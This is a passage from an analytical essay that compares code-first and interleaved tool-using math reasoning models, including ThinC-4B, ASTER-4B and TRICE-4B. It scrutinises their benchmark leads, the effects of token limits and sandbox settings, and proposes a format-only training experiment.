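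The successful attempt contains at least as much overlap. The model worked out 9/5 before running any program, put the value in the comments of its first program, and got 9/5 again when it ran the program after fixing a misspelt `import`. By Hwang and colleagues' standards, this is both role overlap and post-hoc verification. But the model had set up the right equation in words.

### More words before each program

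He and colleagues also measured the effect of the extra words. They trained the same starting model on two kinds of examples, one with long reasoning before each program and one with only a short passage of text.

| Benchmark | 7 billion, short text | 7 billion, long reasoning | 4 billion, short text | 4 billion, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 38.3% | 17.1% | 36.2% |
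| AIME 2025 | 14.2% | 25.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 20.0% |
| 500 MATH problems | 65.6% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Long reasoning roughly doubled accuracy on the competition problems, even though it gives a model more room to work out in words what the code will compute again. With a very small allowance for reasoning at each step, the model sometimes did worse than the short-text version, and the benefit levelled off at large allowances.

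This is evidence against simply shortening the text, but it doesn't test the code-first format. The short-text models still wrote prose between programs and weren't trained to move their reasoning into code. Their training sequences were limited to 7,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 for the others. They also had no reinforcement learning, the stage where the code-first model made all of its gains.

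A second experiment is more relevant to a format whose programs are "connected only by their execution outputs". He and colleagues compared a model that kept its earlier reasoning in the context with one that kept only the tool outputs. Keeping the reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks and raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 25.8% to 30.0%. Code-first models may lose less accuracy than this, since their programs and comments stay in the context and can serve as notes.

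Training also changes how much work an interleaved model duplicates. Zhang and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training, yet ended up with very different habits. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the group's own model made steadily fewer code calls while its accuracy rose, which they interpret as the model dropping redundant calls. Their model also came first when GPT-5 scored the models' planning, modelling and error handling, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 was instructed to mark down long manual reasoning in itself. If the habits of interleaved models vary this much with training, the format can't be the only cause of duplication.

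### A four-point lead for the code-first model

Hwang and colleagues support the format mainly by comparing their model with ASTER-4B, the interleaved model that Zhang and colleagues built from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Hwang's team ran both models itself, with 16 attempts per problem and 32,000 tokens per attempt. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | ThinC-4B (code-first) | ASTER-4B (interleaved) | Lead |
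|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 88.3% ± 8.8 | 78.8% ± 11.5 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% ± 8.8 | 84.6% ± 10.2 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.0% ± 9.8 | 78.8% ± 11.0 | 7.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 74.0% ± 12.7 | 73.1% ± 11.8 | 0.9 |
| BeyondAIME | 56.1% ± 8.1 | 54.0% ± 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | 78.1% ± 4.4 | 73.8% ± 4.7 | 4.3 |

ThinC-4B was at least as accurate on every benchmark, and it used fewer calls per attempt (6.1 against 11.1) and fewer tokens (13,500 against 15,400).

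Most of the lead comes from two AIME exams of 30 problems each. BeyondAIME has 100 problems, so the average lead falls to about 3.5 points if every problem counts equally. The largest lead, on AIME 2024, depends partly on a low score for ASTER-4B, which got 82.3% in Zhang and colleagues' own test.

The lead could be real even though the intervals overlap on every benchmark and on the average. The intervals are far too wide to come from the randomness of 480 attempts, so they must mostly reflect which problems happened to be on the exam. Both models faced the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would cancel much of that uncertainty. If the two models' results were unrelated, the margin on the average lead would be about 6.4 points, and a lead of 4.3 could be chance. If their success rates across problems have a correlation above roughly 0.6, the margin is smaller than the lead.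 A correlation that high is quite plausible for two models with the same origin, and Hwang and colleagues could check it from their existing records.

Even if the four-point lead is real, its cause is uncertain. The conditions were only partly matched, although Hwang and colleagues call them matched. Both models had the same starting model, 17,000 problems for reinforcement learning, algorithm and eight attempts per problem. But ThinC-4B learned from a different teacher than ASTER-4B and from three times as many solutions, and the number of passes through the examples also differed. The teacher alone could easily account for four points, since in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, two equally accurate teachers produced students that used Python very differently.

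### The effect of the token limit

Cheng and colleagues trained a third model, TRICE-4B, from the same Qwen3 model. It interleaves words and code, and its published scores are much higher than those of the code-first model:

| Model | Format | Token limit | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinC-4B | Code-first | 32,000 | 85.8% | 74.0% | 56.1% |
| ASTER-4B | Interleaved | About 30,000 | 85.0% | 73.3% | 53.9% |
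| ASTER-4B, same weights | Interleaved | 90,000 | 90.0% | 77.1% | 61.7% |
| TRICE-4B | Interleaved | 80,000 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 71.3% |

(The ASTER-4B scores here are Zhang and colleagues' own.)

TRICE-4B leads ThinC-4B by 11 to 15 points, but the two scores come from different test conditions. Cheng and colleagues allowed 80,000 tokens and 128 calls per attempt, in a sandbox that keeps variables between calls. An attempt that needs 35,000 tokens fails under a 32,000-token limit but may succeed under theirs.

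Both groups also tested two models that reason only in words, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters:

| Text-only model | Benchmark | Hwang and colleagues, 32,000 tokens | Cheng and colleagues, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | HMMT 2025 | 50.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | BeyondAIME | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | HMMT 2025 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | BeyondAIME | 54.1% | 71.8% |

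On BeyondAIME, the largest model gains 17.7 points from the change of set-up, four times ThinC-4B's average lead over ASTER-4B. The token limit is probably the main cause, but other differences could also contribute. For instance, Cheng and colleagues had a second model judge answers that their script couldn't match to the official one.

The two ASTER-4B rows give a cleaner estimate because one group ran both tests on the same weights. Tripling the token limit added between 3.5 and 7.8 points on four benchmarks, and 5.0 on average. This is also more than the gap between the formats. The gain suggests that a 32,000-token limit favours ThinC-4B, because ASTER-4B writes longer solutions and so probably has more of them cut off. With 90,000 tokens, ASTER-4B beats ThinC-4B's 32,000-token scores on all three benchmarks in the table. ThinC-4B might also improve at the higher limit, but nobody has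 published a score for it there.

The same caution applies to Hwang and colleagues' claim that their small model, ThinC-4B, surpasses the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. ThinC-4B has the higher average score at 32,000 tokens, but at 80,000 the larger model scores about 15 points above ThinC-4B's published results on HMMT and BeyondAIME.

One could instead measure how far each trained model improves on the shared starting model within a single set-up. Averaged over the three benchmarks, TRICE-4B gains 16.4 points over its text-only starting point, ThinC-4B gains 15.6 and ASTER-4B, in Hwang and colleagues' test, gains 14.2. The large differences nearly vanish, but these gains still don't rank the models. A short limit hurts a text-only model most, which inflates gains measured against it, and TRICE-4B had almost no room left to improve on AIME.

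The comparison between TRICE-4B and ASTER-4B at 90,000 tokens is more informative. Both models interleave reasoning with code and started from the same model. TRICE-4B scored 6.7 to 9.6 points higher, even though ASTER-4B had the larger token limit. Cheng and colleagues trained on harder problems, with attempts of up to 65,536 tokens, and used 64 processors for reinforcement learning, while Hwang and colleagues had eight. On this evidence, differences in training between two interleaved models can matter about twice as much as the measured difference between formats.

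### Whether the sandbox kept variables

The earlier doubt about the *CoRT* models also applies to ASTER-4B, because Zhang and colleagues trained it in a sandbox that keeps variables too. Hwang and colleagues list the software libraries in their test environment but do not say whether variables persisted, and the teacher's rules and the attempt they print give conflicting evidence on this.

Losing variables between code executions can be a large handicap. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports a test of a data-analysis agent with and without persistent variables. Over ten runs, the agent's code produced 1,213 errors when variables vanished and 91 when they persisted, mostly because the code referred to things that no longer existed. When variables vanished, the agent also had to process 3.9 times as much text at each round. The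 task was detecting deceptive reviews, so the numbers don't carry over to mathematics, but a model that writes short programs building on each other would have the same problem.

ASTER-4B's scores suggest that it did not lose its variables at every call in Hwang and colleagues' environment. It got 84.6% on AIME 2025, 73.1% on HMMT and 54.0% on BeyondAIME, all within half a point of the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured. A model that lost its variables would be unlikely to match its old results so closely. Its score on AIME 2024 was 3.5 points lower, which is within the range of chance for 480 attempts.

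DemyAgent-4B, another interleaved model, scored 52.9% on HMMT in Zhang and colleagues' test but only 41.5% in Hwang and colleagues', under nearly the same token limit. That gap is larger than chance would produce. On BeyondAIME, however, the model did slightly better in Hwang and colleagues' test, which would be unlikely if their sandbox were breaking its programs. The sandbox therefore seems a poor explanation for ThinC-4B's lead over ASTER-4B, though it may have affected other baselines.

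### Choosing the kind of code for each problem

The code-first format divides the work between language and code the same way for every problem. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right division depends on the problem. The paper distinguishes a calculator pattern, in which the model reasons in words and uses Python for arithmetic or checking, from an algorithmic pattern, in which it turns the whole problem into a program.

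Two failures show why the division of work between language and code matters. Asked for the first ten-digit prime in the decimal expansion of π, a model that tested one block of digits per call ran out of context. A single program that scans the digits finds 5926535897, which starts at the fourth decimal place. Asked for $1000! \div (800! \times 2!)$, a model that computed the factorials directly got an overflow error, while one that first cancelled $800!$ by hand succeeded.

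The second example doesn't really support their point. The program failed because Python's `/` converts the result to a floating-point number, which can't hold a value with 591 digits. Whole-number division avoids the problem without any cancelling:

```python
from math import factorial
print(factorial(1000) // (factorial(800) * factorial(2)))
```

This prints the exact answer. The failure came from one character, and the choice of pattern had little to do with it.

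To teach a model to choose between the two patterns, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solve 10,000 problems in both and pick the more suitable pattern for each. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both solutions, then used preference training to steer it towards the one Gemini had picked. The table shows the results after each step.

| Benchmark | Answers containing code | Answers containing code and correct |
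|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0% → 80.1% | 70.4% → 77.4% |
| 500 MATH problems | 64.0% → 70.5% | 58.2% → 63.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 6.6% → 26.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 as a gain in accuracy, but in their results those figures are the share of answers that contain runnable code. The share of answers that both contained code and were correct rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight.

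Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how often the code led to a right answer. This rate stayed at about 90% on MATH and 97% on GSM8K, so the gains there came from writing code more often, with no sign that the model was choosing a better kind of code. On AIME the rate rose from two in eight to eight in fifteen, which would fit a better choice, but the sample is tiny. The table also leaves out correct answers that contain no code. The untrained model scores 0% on AIME because it never wrote a program, but it may well have solved some problems in words.

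Xu and colleagues support Gemini's choices by reporting that GPT-5 chose the same pattern on 98 of 100 problems. This shows that the two models share a preference, but not that the preferred pattern works better. One could test this by having the small model attempt each problem many times in each pattern and comparing the success rates. Preference training with randomly assigned winners would be a useful control, since even that training might increase the use of code.

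### Many short programs or a few long ones

Interleaved models also differ in the number and length of the programs they write. ASTER-4B writes many short programs, while ThinC-4B writes a few long ones. In one published attempt at an AIME problem, ASTER-4B went through 48 rounds. Cheng and colleagues chose their teacher model partly for its short programs.

Short programs work well only if the sandbox keeps variables between runs; otherwise, long programs are better. Suppose a model writes 11 programs of 137 tokens, the average length in GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, and each program needs everything before it. With saved variables, this takes about 1,500 tokens. If the model has to repeat all the earlier code each time, it takes $137 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 11)$, or about 9,000. The student model that learned from GPT-OSS-120B averages 29 programs. At the same length, these would take about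 4,000 tokens with saved variables and 60,000 without, nearly twice Hwang and colleagues' token limit. A model can avoid repeating code by typing in earlier results as constants, but it may copy them incorrectly.

More rounds are not better on every problem. Kutakh predicted that code written and run step by step would do worst on reworded grade-school questions, and that single programs would do best. In the results described earlier, step-by-step code did do worst, but single programs did not do best.

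Another option is for the model to make its argument in language and treat the output of code as a hint. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence after each problem telling the model to do this. Accuracy fell, but GPT-5 preferred the resulting arguments. Xu and colleagues' calculator pattern is similar, though they graded only final answers. A user who needs a number would give code more of the work than one who needs a proof. Hwang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all trained their models to give numerical answers.

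### An experiment that changes only the format

A fair test would start from one model, such as the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model behind all three systems, and train three versions:

- **Interleaved:** the teacher may write words before every program.
- **Interleaved, without transcription:** the same, but the group discards examples in which a program only repeats an algorithm or calculation from the text.
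- **Code-first:** one plan, then only programs.

The same teacher would write all the examples, and the group would keep only problems the teacher solved in all three styles, so that no version learned from easier problems. The number of examples, the reinforcement learning and the sandbox would also be the same. A sandbox that keeps variables between code blocks is the better choice because it can also run programs that define everything afresh.

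If the code-first model beat both interleaved ones, the improvement would come from the format. If it beat only the ordinary interleaved version, the role overlap would come from the examples, and filtering them would fix it. Each version should be tested at both 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, since a format that saves tokens may be ahead only at the lower limit.

The test needs more problems than the 220 that Hwang and colleagues used. Judging by the width of their intervals, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference would take about 350 problems if the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.7, and nearly 600 if it is 0.5. The test also needs several training runs of each version, because two runs of the same recipe can end at different scores, and none of the three groups reports how large that difference is. Hwang and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight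 processors, so a university laboratory could run an experiment of this size.
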